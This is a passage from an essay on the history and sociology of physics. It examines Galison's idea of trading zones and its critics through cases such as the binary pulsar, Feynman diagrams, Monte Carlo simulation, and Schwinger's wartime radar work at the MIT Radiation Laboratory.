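Critics have said that the comparison with language is only a metaphor. Galison replies that physicists themselves talk about putting an argument "into the language of field theory", and that Kuhn relied just as heavily on ordinary translation when he described scientific revolutions. Galison also asks why algebra or a programming language should not count as a real language. He extends the idea to circuits and other devices, which are combined according to rules, and calls these "wordless pidgins".

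The point about Kuhn is a good one, since anyone who accepts talk of untranslatable theories can hardly object to talk of pidgins. But the more broadly Galison defines language, the less he can learn from linguists. They can check whether a pidgin has fewer subordinate clauses than its parent languages, but it is much harder to say what would show that a circuit is part of a pidgin and not just a useful piece of equipment. The main claim about exchange doesn't depend on this, because Kaufmann's plates could count for or against a theory whether or not anyone calls them words.

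A second objection is that "trade" implies a market, with money, profit and self-interested bargaining. Galison answers that markets are only one form of exchange. People also give gifts, barter, and pass things around a circle until something comes back. Anthropologists have described peasants in Panama who found trading for profit almost incomprehensible.

Even money can mean different things to the people who use it. An anthropological study that Galison cites reports that some peasants in Colombia's Cauca Valley secretly held a banknote while a priest baptised a child, believing that the note would receive the baptism instead. They expected the note to return to them later and bring other notes with it. A landowner's shopkeeper could sell eggs to someone with such a note without knowing what the buyer believed about it.

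This refutes the claim that every exchange needs a market. But Galison's answer doesn't address the fact that a theorist can go on using a prediction after giving it to an experimenter, while a trader who sells a pot no longer has it. The comparison with trade also makes exchange sound voluntary and equal, which it often isn't.

The most serious objection to the idea of a trading zone is that it applies to everything. If every culture is already a mixture, people are always trading and the term explains nothing. Galison responds that a trading zone needs distinct groups, each with methods, values and meanings that tend to go together. The groups don't have to be pure or unchanging. A university can begin as a seminary and become a research institution, and people still recognise it as the same university. But sometimes there are no distinct groups. Galison thinks, for instance, that dividing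 Gregor Mendel's work on heredity into theoretical and experimental biology would distort it.

That is a real restriction, but he gives no rule for how closely methods and values must be linked before they define a group. Historians must judge each case, and those who expect subcultures may find them too easily.

The idea also doesn't predict when an exchange will succeed. Galison mentions disputes about water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had irreconcilable values and some early meetings "exploded". The groups eventually negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water. He says it would be valuable to know why some disputes can progress this way while others can't, and treats the question as unsolved.

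### Boundary objects

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the related idea of boundary objects, which several groups use in their own ways while recognising them as the same things. Their examples came from the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where amateur collectors contributed specimens of Californian wildlife and professionals in different fields used the same specimens for different purposes.

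A boundary object is a thing, whereas a trading zone is a setting where people exchange things according to rules. Galison suggests that a boundary object is like a noun in a wordless language. Nouns alone do not make a language, and the Californian specimens never became a field of their own as biochemistry did. Two groups can also share a boundary object with very little contact. A zoologist can study a skin years after an amateur labelled it, and need not ask what the amateur thought it was for.

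Kaufmann's photographic plate became part of an exchange because the theorists had agreed on how to calculate *e*/*m* from its curve and which formulas to compare with the result. If each theorist had taken a copy and interpreted it privately, the plate could have been just a boundary object.

Sometimes people share only a procedure. Suppose two telegraph operators want to synchronise their clocks, and a signal takes two millionths of a second to make the round trip between them. The first sends a signal at noon, and when it arrives, the second sets the clock there to one millionth of a second past noon. French military geographers used this method every day to measure longitude, and Poincaré, who worked on longitude himself, used it both in physics and in his philosophical writing about time. Galison says the method belonged to no one of these subjects in particular, just as Times Square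 belongs no more to Broadway than to Seventh Avenue.

A shared procedure helps only if people care about the outcome. Lorentz was ready to give up his theory because of Kaufmann's measurements, and the Norwegian mathematicians found a mistake in their own program. Groups that disagree about meaning can therefore remain in one field if they agree on how to compare results and each accepts that a mismatch may be its own fault.

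## People, languages and calculations that link the groups

The experimenter Kaufmann and the electron theorists could follow each other's work. Later in the century, connecting a theory's equations to an instrument's readings usually took much more work, and some physicists made a career of it. Particle physicists call them phenomenologists. They work out what a theory implies for a particular experiment and tell theorists what is consistent with the data. In interviews for *Making expert processes visible* (2022), a study of how theorists reason, one phenomenologist described a project to define the experimental signs that would count as evidence for a new particle.

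More mathematical theorists have not always respected this kind of work. In *Linking the subcultures of physics*, the sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo (2014) quotes the theorist Anthony Zee's complaint that people who craft theories to fit data "get out as much as they put in". But experimenters have nothing to test if a theorist never derives a measurable quantity.

### From a formula to the arrival of a pulse

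The steps are easiest to see in a case from astronomy that *Relativistic Lighthouses* (Kennefick 2018) reconstructs partly from interviews. In 1974 the radio astronomers Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found a pulsar orbiting an unseen companion once every eight hours, or just under. A pulsar is a collapsed star that sends out a radio pulse each time it spins. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, two such stars should lose energy by giving off gravitational waves and slowly spiral together. Einstein had published a formula for this energy loss, the quadrupole formula, in 1918.

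Nobody could hope to detect the waves from this pair directly. Robert Wagoner, a theorist at Stanford, worked out what a radio telescope might detect instead. As the stars lose energy, their orbit shrinks and they go round it faster, so the orbital period *P* gets shorter. With modern values for the masses (about 1.44 and 1.39 times the sun's), the formula gives

d*P*/d*t* ≈ −2.4 × 10⁻¹².

This is about twelve times the rate for a circular orbit with the same period, because the real orbit is elongated and the stars radiate most when they are close together. Even so, the period shortens by only 76 millionths of a second a year. The effect builds up, however, because each orbit starts slightly earlier than it otherwise would. After a time *t*, the stars reach their closest approach early by about

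½ × (2.4 × 10⁻¹² / *P*) × *t*².

Since *P* is about 27,900 seconds, they are 0.7 seconds early after four years and 4.3 seconds early after ten.

The astronomers worked in the other direction, from the pulses to the orbit. Pulses take longer to reach Earth when the pulsar is on the far side of its orbit, so they could work out its position at any moment from the pattern of delays. In 1978 Taylor announced that the orbit was shrinking as the formula predicted. Astrophysicists checked whether gas around the stars or tides in the companion could have caused the same shrinkage.

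In the 1980s, better measurements differed slightly from the prediction. Taylor and Thibault Damour, a French theorist, showed that the measured rate was affected by the relative acceleration of the sun and the pulsar, which follow different paths around the galaxy. Once they corrected for this, the measurements agreed with the prediction again. Physicists could then assume that the formula was right and use the pulses to study the galaxy's rotation.

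Clifford Will, an American theorist, did similar calculations for rival theories of gravity. In Nathan Rosen's theory, the waves carried away negative energy, so the stars would have moved apart. Some theorists would have rejected the theory for that reason alone. Will told Kennefick that his attitude was "slightly more phenomenological", and that he preferred to compare even a strange prediction with the observations. When Will said in a lecture in Haifa that the pulsar had ruled out Rosen's theory, Rosen stood up, agreed, and said he had a new theory.

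### Feynman diagrams

Experimenters could do some of this work themselves if they had the rules. Bjorken and Drell provided the rules in their first textbook, using diagrams that Richard Feynman had introduced in 1948. Each diagram shows one way a collision could happen, with a line for each particle and a point wherever particles meet. Each line and point stands for a mathematical factor, and the physicist adds up the diagrams' contributions.

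For electrons and light, a diagram with two extra points usually contributes about 1/137 as much, so the simplest few diagrams are enough. Adding one diagram raises the predicted strength of the electron's magnetism by 1/(2π × 137), or 0.116 per cent. An experimenter can compare this figure with a measurement without knowing how to prove the rules. Galison reports that Bjorken and Drell suggested the rules might outlive the theory behind them, with the diagrams becoming the foundation and field theory a mere "superstructure".

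In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser traced how Feynman diagrams spread around the world. He found that physicists learned them mainly from one another, and that many of the early teachers had learned them from Freeman Dyson's circle in Princeton. As the diagrams spread, people used them differently. Some theorists made increasingly exact calculations about electrons and light. Others studied the strong force, where adding two points to a diagram multiplied its contribution by about 15 instead of dividing it by 137. Complicated diagrams therefore mattered more than simple ones, and physicists could not get a reliable answer by adding them up. In 1951 Feynman warned Fermi not to believe any strong-force calculation that used the diagrams.

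Theorists of the strong force continued to draw Feynman diagrams, for instance to keep track of which processes were possible. At Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew kept the diagrams but tried to do without field theory. Galison counts such diagrams among his wordless languages, and he calls Kaiser's work central to the subject. But a language needs common rules, and the physicists Kaiser studied often shared the diagrams without agreeing on how they could legitimately be used, so the diagrams were more clearly a common tool than a common language.

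### Monte Carlo simulation

Another shared tool came from nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos. Designers there needed to know how neutrons would spread and multiply inside a bomb, but they couldn't solve the equations for realistic shapes or build and explode every design. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of following many imaginary neutrons and choosing at random what happened to each one. He and John von Neumann developed the idea for the first electronic computers, and it became known as the Monte Carlo method, after the casino.

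The computer gives a neutron a starting position, direction and speed. It then picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and moves the neutron a distance

*d* = −*λ* ln *u*,

where *λ* is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. Another random number decides whether the nucleus deflects the neutron, absorbs it or splits. The computer repeats these steps until the neutron has escaped or disappeared, and then starts on the next.

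Suppose that 3,000 out of 10,000 simulated neutrons survive. The estimated survival rate is 30 per cent, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046,

or about 0.46 percentage points. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many neutrons. Extra trials can't correct a wrong value of *λ*, though, and a million neutrons would then give a very precise wrong answer. The Gargamelle group had this sort of worry when it fired protons into its chamber to check its simulation of neutron cascades.

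Galison argues that Monte Carlo became a trading language for theorists, experimenters, engineers and chemists. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, cite this argument and find a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They linked about 215,000 articles on complex systems by their shared references. *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of computing routines, did more than any other work to connect different specialties. Papers on analysing data from gene chips made up only 2.3 per cent of the work on neural networks but accounted for 46 per cent of its links with biology. This supports the idea that a small group with a useful method can connect much larger ones, although two people can cite the same handbook without reading each other's papers.

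Physicists argued about whether simulation was theory or experiment. According to Galison, some called it part of experiment because no two runs came out the same. Others thought it represented nature better than equations did, because nature and the simulation both involved irreducible chance. Neither argument is very convincing, because a computer that starts from the same random numbers repeats a run exactly, and people also use Monte Carlo methods to calculate areas, where nothing in the problem is random. Simulation resembles theory in one important respect: its results follow from what the programmer has assumed. But people who run simulations work much as experimenters do, looking for errors and varying the conditions to see whether a result persists.

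Galison says that neither theorists nor experimenters accepted the specialists as their own. This could affect how colleagues treated their results. Reyes-Galindo cites a dispute, also studied by Kennefick, in which experts in general relativity rejected outsiders' simulations that contradicted the standard view. The outsiders had trouble answering, partly because they had little standing among relativists and didn't fully understand what relativists would count as evidence.

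### Learning another group's language

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff, began long-term fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade he found he could join in their technical conversations, though he couldn't do their work. He called this ability interactional expertise.

*Expertise revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO. Using a case borrowed from a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins said that Barish couldn't build the big detectors with confidence before doing more basic research on noise in a 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype could already measure displacements almost as small as LIGO required. He said that the new detectors would have arms a hundred times longer, so the same displacement would reveal a wave a hundred times weaker,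 and that the remaining work was engineering.

Collins and Evans claim that, in principle, someone who learns about a field only by talking with its specialists can become as fluent in its language as they are, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart. They tested this claim on blind people, who spend their lives among people who talk about seeing. They expected to find a point where fluency failed, and were surprised when they didn't. In a 2006 test of Collins himself, nine gravitational-wave physicists compared his written answers with a real physicist's. Seven couldn't tell which were which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

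These results are striking, but Collins and Evans admit that it is hard to show that someone learned purely from talk. They also suggest that people who have only the language would gradually lose it if they stopped talking to practitioners. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins puts activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level, and that he misunderstands how knowledge depends on having a body.

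In *Trading zones revisited* (2017), Collins, Evans and Gorman make interactional expertise part of a wider scheme that they first published in 2007. The scheme classifies exchanges between groups by how much coercion brings the groups together and how similar they eventually become.

| | The groups become alike | The groups stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary | Inter-language: they develop a new language, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: they share an object, or some people learn the other group's language |
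| Mostly coerced | Subversive: one group's ways replace the other's | Enforced: one group does what the other specifies, without having to understand why |

Gravitational-wave physics provides examples of people who link groups that stay different. Before LIGO detected any waves, its physicists needed to know how astronomers would respond to an alert telling them where to point their telescopes. Some spent time with astronomers and came back as ambassadors who could say how the astronomers would react. One wrote to colleagues in December 2016 that the astronomers would rather have too many alerts than too few. LIGO could also take in what Collins and colleagues call referred experts, such as former astrophysicists who brought their old field's way of thinking with them. Both roles became less necessary as gravitational-wave physics began to merge with astronomy.

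An enforced exchange can be as ordinary as a contractor installing a seismometer to LIGO's specifications without knowing that physicists will use it to discard data spoiled by tremors. This works only if the customer can specify exactly what they need in advance. Collins and his Cardiff colleagues once hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments, expecting the firm to adapt the program as it learned what they wanted. The firm charged extra for every change, and they eventually employed their own programmer.

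Galison and Collins disagree about what an outsider learns. Galison treats interactional expertise as a limiting case of his own idea, in which the outsider picks up a simplified way of talking that leaves out the mathematics. Collins and Evans think the outsider learns the specialists' spoken language. Collins and colleagues also regard a new contact language as one of several ways for groups to communicate. Another is for an ambassador to learn the other group's language, which doesn't require that group to change how it talks.

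Collins's test can't settle this disagreement, because it left out calculation, which is what Galison says the simplified language lacks. The answer also depends on how literally Galison means the comparison with pidgins. *Ethnography of high-energy physics* (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which he calls the comparison a useful "metaphor", but by 2010 he was defending such languages as real ones. Collins and colleagues have the better case on the practical question, because two groups can work together for years without inventing a third language if a few people can learn the other side's.

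### Trust

Most physicists have to rely on others to act as ambassadors. Reyes-Galindo, a former theoretical physicist, interviewed more than twenty theorists at eight universities about how they used experimental results. One senior theorist told him that a person could do excellent theoretical physics without knowing how to tighten a screw. Moments later the same man called experiment a fundamental guide and said that theorists must know its limitations.

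Reyes-Galindo explains this by distinguishing three kinds of trust. Theorists who work closely with experimenters can judge them personally. Theorists who are further away trust someone else to have done the checking. A young string theorist said that he could understand the Large Hadron Collider if he spent three years on it, but that would take three years away from string theory. He assumed that other theorists, such as those working full time at CERN, already understood it. People who are furthest away stop doubting and use the published result.

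A leader of one LIGO data-analysis team didn't know the people at the detector well enough to telephone them about a problem. One of his doctoral students spent four months at the detector and could then explain to the team what an odd feature in the data meant. An ambassador was not enough for LIGO's data analysts and specialists in simulating black holes, who had such difficulty understanding one another that they set up a group called NINJA, partly to create a common language. LIGO therefore used both Collins's solution, the ambassador, and something very like Galison's, the common language.

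Physicists sometimes don't know who will take their results further. One theorist, who used computers to study quarks, could calculate one number needed to predict a particle's decay rate. He published it and expected other theorists, whom he couldn't name, to combine it with the parts he couldn't calculate and pass the prediction to experimenters. Reyes-Galindo, who interviewed him, later discovered that the theorist had once cited a physics article Reyes-Galindo had co-written. Neither had realised this during the interview.

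Other researchers have doubted that trust matters so much. Wesley Shrum and colleagues studied many large collaborations and found that trust had little to do with whether members thought a project had succeeded. Reyes-Galindo answers that they mostly measured personal trust and that their own results leave an important role for trust in institutions. The distinction is reasonable, but his interviews show only how theorists justify their trust and can't establish whether it is deserved. Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes argue that trust depends on scientists meeting in person, so replacing conferences with online meetings could do serious harm.

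### How much language the pulsar needed

The binary pulsar is a good check on these ideas, because the astronomers who measured it had little contact with specialists in gravitational waves. Even so, they could talk to theorists without much trouble. Taylor and Hulse had both taken a course in relativity. Soon after the discovery, Taylor bought a pile of textbooks at a Boston bookshop and spent months reading them.

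They did need some special help. Joel Weisberg, who worked with Taylor on the later measurements, remembered a failed attempt to collaborate with a theorist who "couldn't give us specific things to test". Damour could, although Weisberg stressed that he succeeded partly because he was brilliant, not only because of language. Theorists had also developed a standard set of parameters for comparing theories of gravity with observations, but it assumed weak gravity, so Will and others had to devise something similar for the pulsar. Kennefick considers this a fair example of a pidgin, but it only helped physicists compare predictions from different theories, not judge whether someone had derived a prediction correctly.

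That was a serious gap, because theorists had been arguing for years about the quadrupole formula. Einstein had derived it for weak gravity, and some relativists doubted that it applied to two stars held together by their own gravity. Taylor didn't know about the dispute until he announced his result in Munich in 1978 and someone asked which prediction he meant. He had assumed that everyone else knew how to calculate the prediction. The chairman, Thomas Gold, whispered the name of a well-known textbook, and Taylor repeated it. He later realised that the book gave the calculation only as an exercise for students.

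The theorists Taylor knew best were confident in the formula and hadn't thought the doubts worth mentioning. He now left the argument to the theorists and concentrated on the measurements. The sceptics, in turn, lacked the standing in astronomy to challenge his data. Two of them asked for a copy, and he sent a magnetic tape, but a year later they told him other problems had distracted them. For a long time nobody had an equally good second system to measure, and most physicists accepted the result because they knew how careful Taylor was.

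The doubts faded in the mid-1980s and the formula held up, so Taylor's ignorance of them did no lasting harm. If the sceptics had been right, he would have announced that general relativity had passed a test when nobody had correctly worked out what it predicted. He and the theorists shared enough language to compare two numbers, but nobody had told him that one was in dispute. Groups that can't check each other's work can remain in one field if some people understand both sides well enough to pass on doubts as well as results, and if everyone else has good reason to trust those people.

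## Shared laboratories, patrons and unequal power

The astronomers who timed the binary pulsar chose their own problem and mostly chose whom to consult. Physicists and engineers had less choice during the Second World War, when governments urgently needed radar, which locates ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. The sets in use around 1940 worked at wavelengths of 1.5 to 15 metres, according to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022). Microwaves are much shorter, so an antenna small enough for an aircraft could send them out in a narrow beam. The British had invented a device that produced microwaves, and an American committee decided to set up a central laboratory to develop microwave radar.

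The physicist Lee DuBridge agreed on 16 October 1940 to run the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By the end of the month a small group was at work in room 4-133. The founders chose the name so that outsiders would think of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, whose research then seemed to have no military use.

### Room 4-133

A radar set of the time had five main parts. The modulator supplied pulses of power to the magnetron, which turned them into microwaves. The antenna sent these out and collected the echoes, the receiver separated the echoes from noise, and the indicator displayed them on a screen. Galison shows that the founders divided their staff and space among these five parts.

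Physicists and engineers sat together in the wartime laboratory. William Tuller, an electrical engineer, had the desk next to Henry Neher, who had studied cosmic rays. In the corner used for indicator work, an engineer who used to record sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer worked beside a physicist from Yale. Theorists had no desks at first and came in occasionally as consultants, just as they had visited experimenters' laboratories before the war.

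One experimenter argued at the time that people from different groups needed to work side by side. He thought that seminars left out too much to be useful and that colleagues often didn't read the written reports. But working side by side became harder as the laboratory grew. According to the American Institute of Physics, it went from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, and designed nearly half the radar deployed in the war.

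### Why ordinary circuit theory failed

An engineer designing an ordinary radio circuit can ignore the size of the components. At a frequency of 1 MHz, a radio wave is 300 metres long, so a component 5 centimetres across covers only one six-thousandth of a wave, and the wave's voltage hardly varies from one end to the other. At 3,000 MHz the wave is 10 centimetres long, so the same component covers half of it, and one end can be positive while the other is negative. At this frequency, ordinary wires also radiate away much of the energy.

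Engineers therefore sent microwaves through hollow metal pipes called waveguides, in which voltage and current have no single obvious definition. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields, but the fields around a junction or a piece of metal in the pipe were much too complicated to work out afresh for each design.

Julian Schwinger, until then a nuclear theorist, joined the laboratory in 1943 and soon led its theoretical work. According to Milton's *Julian Schwinger* (2008), Schwinger had difficulty communicating with the electrical engineers and found ways to express his results in quantities they understood.

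The engineers already had a trick called the equivalent circuit. A loudspeaker, for example, has a moving cone and a magnet, but an engineer designing an amplifier only needs to know how it responds to a current. The engineer can replace the loudspeaker, on paper, with a few electrical components that respond the same way.

A simple case shows how much detail this can remove. Suppose a sealed box contains a 12-volt battery and two 6-ohm resistors in series, with terminals on either side of the second resistor. With nothing connected, the terminals give 6 volts. If a wire joins them, 2 amperes flow. For any steady current *I* that someone draws from the box, the voltage is

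*V* = 6 − 3*I*.

A box containing a 6-volt battery and one 3-ohm resistor would give exactly the same voltages, so nobody could tell the boxes apart by measuring at the terminals. An engineer can design the rest of the circuit using only those two numbers.

Schwinger began with a more abstract method, the scattering matrix, which is an array of numbers relating the waves that leave a junction to the waves that enter it. If an obstacle in a pipe reflects a wave with 0.6 of its original height and absorbs nothing, the wave that gets through must have 0.8 of the original height, because energy is proportional to the square of the height and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

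He later turned to equivalent circuits. For a thin obstacle that absorbs nothing, the circuit needs only one component, whose strength at a given frequency is a single number, *b*. The share of the power that the obstacle reflects is

*b*² / (4 + *b*²).

If *b* is 1.5, the share is 36 per cent, as in the example above. The fields near the obstacle are complicated, but they die away within a short distance along the pipe. Once a theorist has calculated *b*, an engineer can therefore use it in standard circuit formulas without knowing those fields.

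According to Milton, who was later his student, Schwinger usually went home in the morning as everyone else was arriving, so he did not learn all this by sitting next to an engineer. He did lecture to the other staff towards the end of the war, and Milton's memoir, *My Years with Julian Schwinger* (2018), describes how a colleague transcribed many of the lectures and made copies. Schwinger also worked closely with Nathan Marcuvitz. According to a biographical article, *Nathan Marcuvitz*, Marcuvitz showed the theorists how to put their solutions in engineering terms and directed the measurements to check them. Galison's best example of exchange between physicists and engineers therefore probably owed less to working side by side than to an intermediary of the kind Collins describes.

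### From waveguides to the electron

After the war Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electrons and light. Theorists had been stuck on it since the 1930s because of the infinities that renormalisation later dealt with. One came from the extra mass that Abraham and Lorentz had attributed to the electron's own field. The mass that experimenters measure is

*m* = *m*₀ + *δm*,

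where *m*₀ is the mass the electron would have without its field and *δm* is what the field adds. In quantum theory *δm* came out infinite. So did the field's effect on the energy of an electron in a hydrogen atom, and theorists had usually ignored that effect.

In 1947 experimenters using microwave techniques showed that the effect was real and small. Hans Bethe quickly saw how to remove the worst of the infinity. A free electron has the same kind of infinite energy, which its measured mass already includes, so Bethe calculated the energy of an electron in the atom and subtracted that of a free electron with the same average kinetic energy. Schwinger extended this reasoning to a relativistic theory, absorbing the infinities into the measured mass and charge. By December he had also calculated the small correction to the electron's magnetism that physicists later obtained from a single Feynman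 diagram.

Galison argues that Schwinger was applying what he had learned from the radio engineers:

| | Obstacle in a waveguide | Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Detail to set aside | Fields close to the obstacle | Processes at very high energies |
| What experimenters measure | Waves some distance away | Energy levels, magnetism, scattering |
| What replaces the detail | Values in an equivalent circuit | Measured mass and charge |
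| Could theorists calculate the detail? | In principle | No, the answer was infinite |

The last row shows a limit of the comparison that Galison doesn't make explicit. Maxwell's equations describe the fields near an obstacle, so leaving those fields out is a convenience, whereas theorists working on the electron had no finite answer to leave out.

Schwinger's testimony supports part of this. In *Tomonaga Sin-Itiro*, a lecture he gave in Tokyo in 1980, Schwinger (2008) recalled learning from waveguides to "isolate those inner structural aspects that are not probed" in a given experiment. He said he had soon applied the lesson to nuclear forces, and that this viewpoint "would lead" to renormalisation. Galison quotes the passage but changes "would lead" to "led me", marking the change, and leaves out the sentence about nuclear forces.

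Schwinger was referring to the discovery that when slow neutrons and protons collide, the outcome depends mainly on two numbers, almost regardless of the exact shape of the force between them. This is much like a sealed box with two terminals. The discovery came between the radar work and the work on electrons.

But Galison goes further than the testimony when he writes that Schwinger decided in 1947 to proceed by analogy with circuits. Schwinger didn't say this in the lecture, and he also described a second route. Near the end of the war he studied the radiation from electrons moving in circles, because physicists wanted to build new accelerators. He found that one part of an electron's reaction to its own field carries away energy and the other adds to its mass. In a 1988 interview quoted by Milton, Schwinger said the ideas of mass renormalisation "were already present" in this work, which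 was a physics problem he could solve without engineers' rules. Still, he said in Tokyo that it had shown him "again" the advantage of setting aside what experiments cannot reach, so he saw the two routes as connected.

The physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga worked on microwaves for Japan during the war and, like Schwinger, began with a scattering matrix. But he thought it artificial to keep using impedance, the engineers' ratio of voltage to current, when neither voltage nor current had a unique definition. After the war he read about the new hydrogen measurement in an American weekly magazine, and by the end of 1947 he too had worked out how to renormalise mass and charge. He did this without first adopting the engineers' language, which suggests that Schwinger didn't need it either. Richard Feynman, who had spent the war working on the atomic bomb, reached equivalent results by another route.

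None of this rules out Galison's account of how Schwinger came to the idea. The account would be much weaker if Schwinger had used the method before he met any engineers, but the one early paper that might show this suggests he had not. In that paper, which he wrote at sixteen on quantum electrodynamics, he discarded the electron's infinite self-energy, as older theorists did, instead of absorbing it into the measured mass. His notes from 1947, some of which survive, would be a better test. Any mention of circuits in them would be stronger evidence than a recollection from more than thirty years later. For now, it is reasonable to believe that wartime work made Schwinger readier to think in this way, but it is hard to say how much of that he owed to engineers.

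### Who supplied the words and who supplied the rules

Radio engineers had much less prestige than theoretical physicists before the war, and physicists controlled the radar programme. The physicists could have treated the engineers as contractors who just carried out orders, an arrangement that Collins and colleagues call "enforced". But the physicists didn't know how to design working radar sets, and the engineers couldn't make effective microwave circuits without the physicists' calculations.

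Some linguists have argued that when groups of unequal power form a contact language, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, where the physicists supplied the terms and the engineers, who had less power, changed how the physicists reasoned by supplying the rules for combining those terms in a calculation.

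The rules of circuit calculation did come from the engineers, but so did the vocabulary, which is a problem for Galison. Schwinger expressed his results as impedances and admittances, which were engineers' terms, and said that long before the war ended he was "speaking the language of the engineers". Galison could reply that the words had acquired new meanings, since physicists now calculated the quantities from fields inside a pipe. This is true, but it makes his suggestion hard to test, because almost any shared word could then count as a contribution from either side. Galison does say that the pattern may not hold everywhere.

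In Japan the physicists made fewer concessions. Tatsuoki Miyazima recalled visiting naval engineers who were developing magnetrons and finding their way of talking completely foreign. Each time, he told Tomonaga how little he had understood. After a month or so Tomonaga solved the engineers' problem as a physicist would, explaining the electrons' motion with a method from astronomy for calculating how orbits slowly change. Yet he wrote that electrical engineers, as well as theorists, should have a say in whether his matrix was better than impedance.

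Engineers' influence on theory also had limits. Renormalisation was useful, but it did not meet Dirac's standard for a theory, and he opposed it until his death in 1984.

### Separate groups in one building

Physicists liked how the Radiation Laboratory had worked, and before the war ended some were planning a large peacetime laboratory in the eastern United States on the same lines. One proposal from 1944 and 1945 called for a factory-like building with movable partitions and no panelled offices, even for the director. Its author wanted less hierarchy, but nobody proposed to abolish the distinction between theorists, experimenters and engineers. Galison also discusses science buildings of about 1961 at Brandeis and the University of Virginia, whose layouts kept theory and experiment strictly apart.

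Fermilab tried to give theorists both company and independence. Its founders knew they would need theorists, who would want to see other theorists. They planned a weekly "theory day" to bring in colleagues from nearby universities, and in 1969 they drew up a proposal for a Theoretical Physics Center at the laboratory.

The proposal let theorists choose their own topics. Many would presumably work on particle physics, the accelerator's purpose. But they could also study gravitation, astrophysics, nuclear structure or quantum liquids, such as very cold helium, and move between subjects, so a theorist at Fermilab could spend years on questions that no experiment there would answer.

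By 1978 the laboratory held a joint seminar for theorists and experimenters every Friday, but according to a report from that year, they met more often in the third-floor offices, in the cafeteria and lounge, and at airports. These are the laboratory's own documents, so they are better evidence of what its managers wanted than of how much the two groups learned from each other. They do show that the managers did not expect one group to turn into the other.

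### What the patrons paid for

The Radiation Laboratory had an annual budget of $13 million and industrial contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lee A. DuBridge*. No university physics department could have paid for that. DuBridge calls the laboratory a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*.

Physicists continued to benefit from military work after the war. Officials declassified nearly all electronic instruments because they decided that most would not, by themselves, reveal how they had been used in radar or nuclear weapons. Experimenters could then put radar oscillators and pulse analysers to new uses. Jeff Hughes calls this "spin-in" because physicists were taking in products from industry and the military, whereas people more often talk about useful products coming out of physics.

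State money also helped to create secure jobs. Tomonaga found no post when he graduated in 1929, so he stayed at his university as an unpaid assistant. In 1932 he moved to RIKEN, a private research institute in Tokyo funded partly by patents on making sake. In 1945 Harvard hired Schwinger as an associate professor, and Columbia and Berkeley soon made him offers too. Two prominent physicists cannot represent the whole job market. But a group can hardly keep its own standards for long if its members have no posts of their own, because a theorist whose salary depends on an experimenter may find it hard to tell the experimenter that a result makes no sense.

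A sceptic could conclude that patrons held physics together, and that exchange simply followed from patrons putting people in the same building. The end of the Radiation Laboratory seems to support this. The laboratory closed on 31 December 1945 and most of its staff returned to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Galison himself mentions pidgins from the Korean War that disappeared when the fighting stopped.

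The techniques survived, and microwave electronics became a subject that students could learn without first training in field theory or radio engineering. Some of the staff and much of the approach to management went into Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1952. Lincoln was also a defence laboratory, so it is not evidence of what happens without a military patron.

Other cases are better evidence against the sceptic. Kaufmann and the electron theorists exchanged results decades before governments paid for physics on this scale, and no government pushed string theorists and mathematicians to work together. Governments did spend heavily on nuclear research after 1945, but neutronics died out anyway. Money could bring physicists and engineers into room 4-133, but they still had to work out how to calculate the effect of an obstacle in a waveguide, and at first neither group's methods worked.

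Patrons may explain why different specialists shared an aim, which exchange alone does not explain. Alan Chalmers objects that people who trade need not have any common aim, whereas the different specialists in particle physics surely thought they were contributing to one enterprise. At the Radiation Laboratory, the government supplied the aim of winning the war with working radar. Later, theorists and experimenters both had an interest in persuading the government to build the next accelerator.

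Harry Marks makes the related criticism that Galison explains what physicists wanted from the military but not why the military gave it to them. Marks can't tell from the book why anyone in government agreed to finance the time projection chamber in the 1970s. He points to Harvey Sapolsky's work on the Office of Naval Research, which examines how rivalry between and within the armed services benefited scientists.

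This gap matters for Galison's larger claim, although he can fairly answer that he was writing about detectors and that other historians have studied the patrons. The freedom that Fermilab offered was fairly safe if officials valued theory for its own sake. But if they tolerated theory as a cheap way to keep physicists available for the next war, that freedom could have ended as soon as their priorities changed. We can't tell from his evidence about laboratories which was closer to the truth.

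In large-scale physics, groups of unequal standing could work together without merging if each could do something the others needed, and if a patron would pay for shared machines and for jobs that didn't depend on pleasing the other groups.

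## Cases where exchange stopped or one group absorbed another

At times physicists have lost the data or money their work depended on, and some groups have merged or died out. These cases are a better test of which conditions for coexistence mattered than the successes are, because in the successes most of the conditions held at once.

### How string theory left experiment behind

String theory began as an attempt to explain data. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano used the observed behaviour of hadrons to find a formula for how they scatter, and other theorists realised that the formula described vibrating strings. Physicists later found that hadrons consist of quarks and explained hadrons with a different theory, quantum chromodynamics (QCD). But the string equations contained a massless particle that matched no hadron. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz pointed out that it had the properties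 of a graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. String theory might therefore combine gravity with quantum mechanics, which no accepted theory did.

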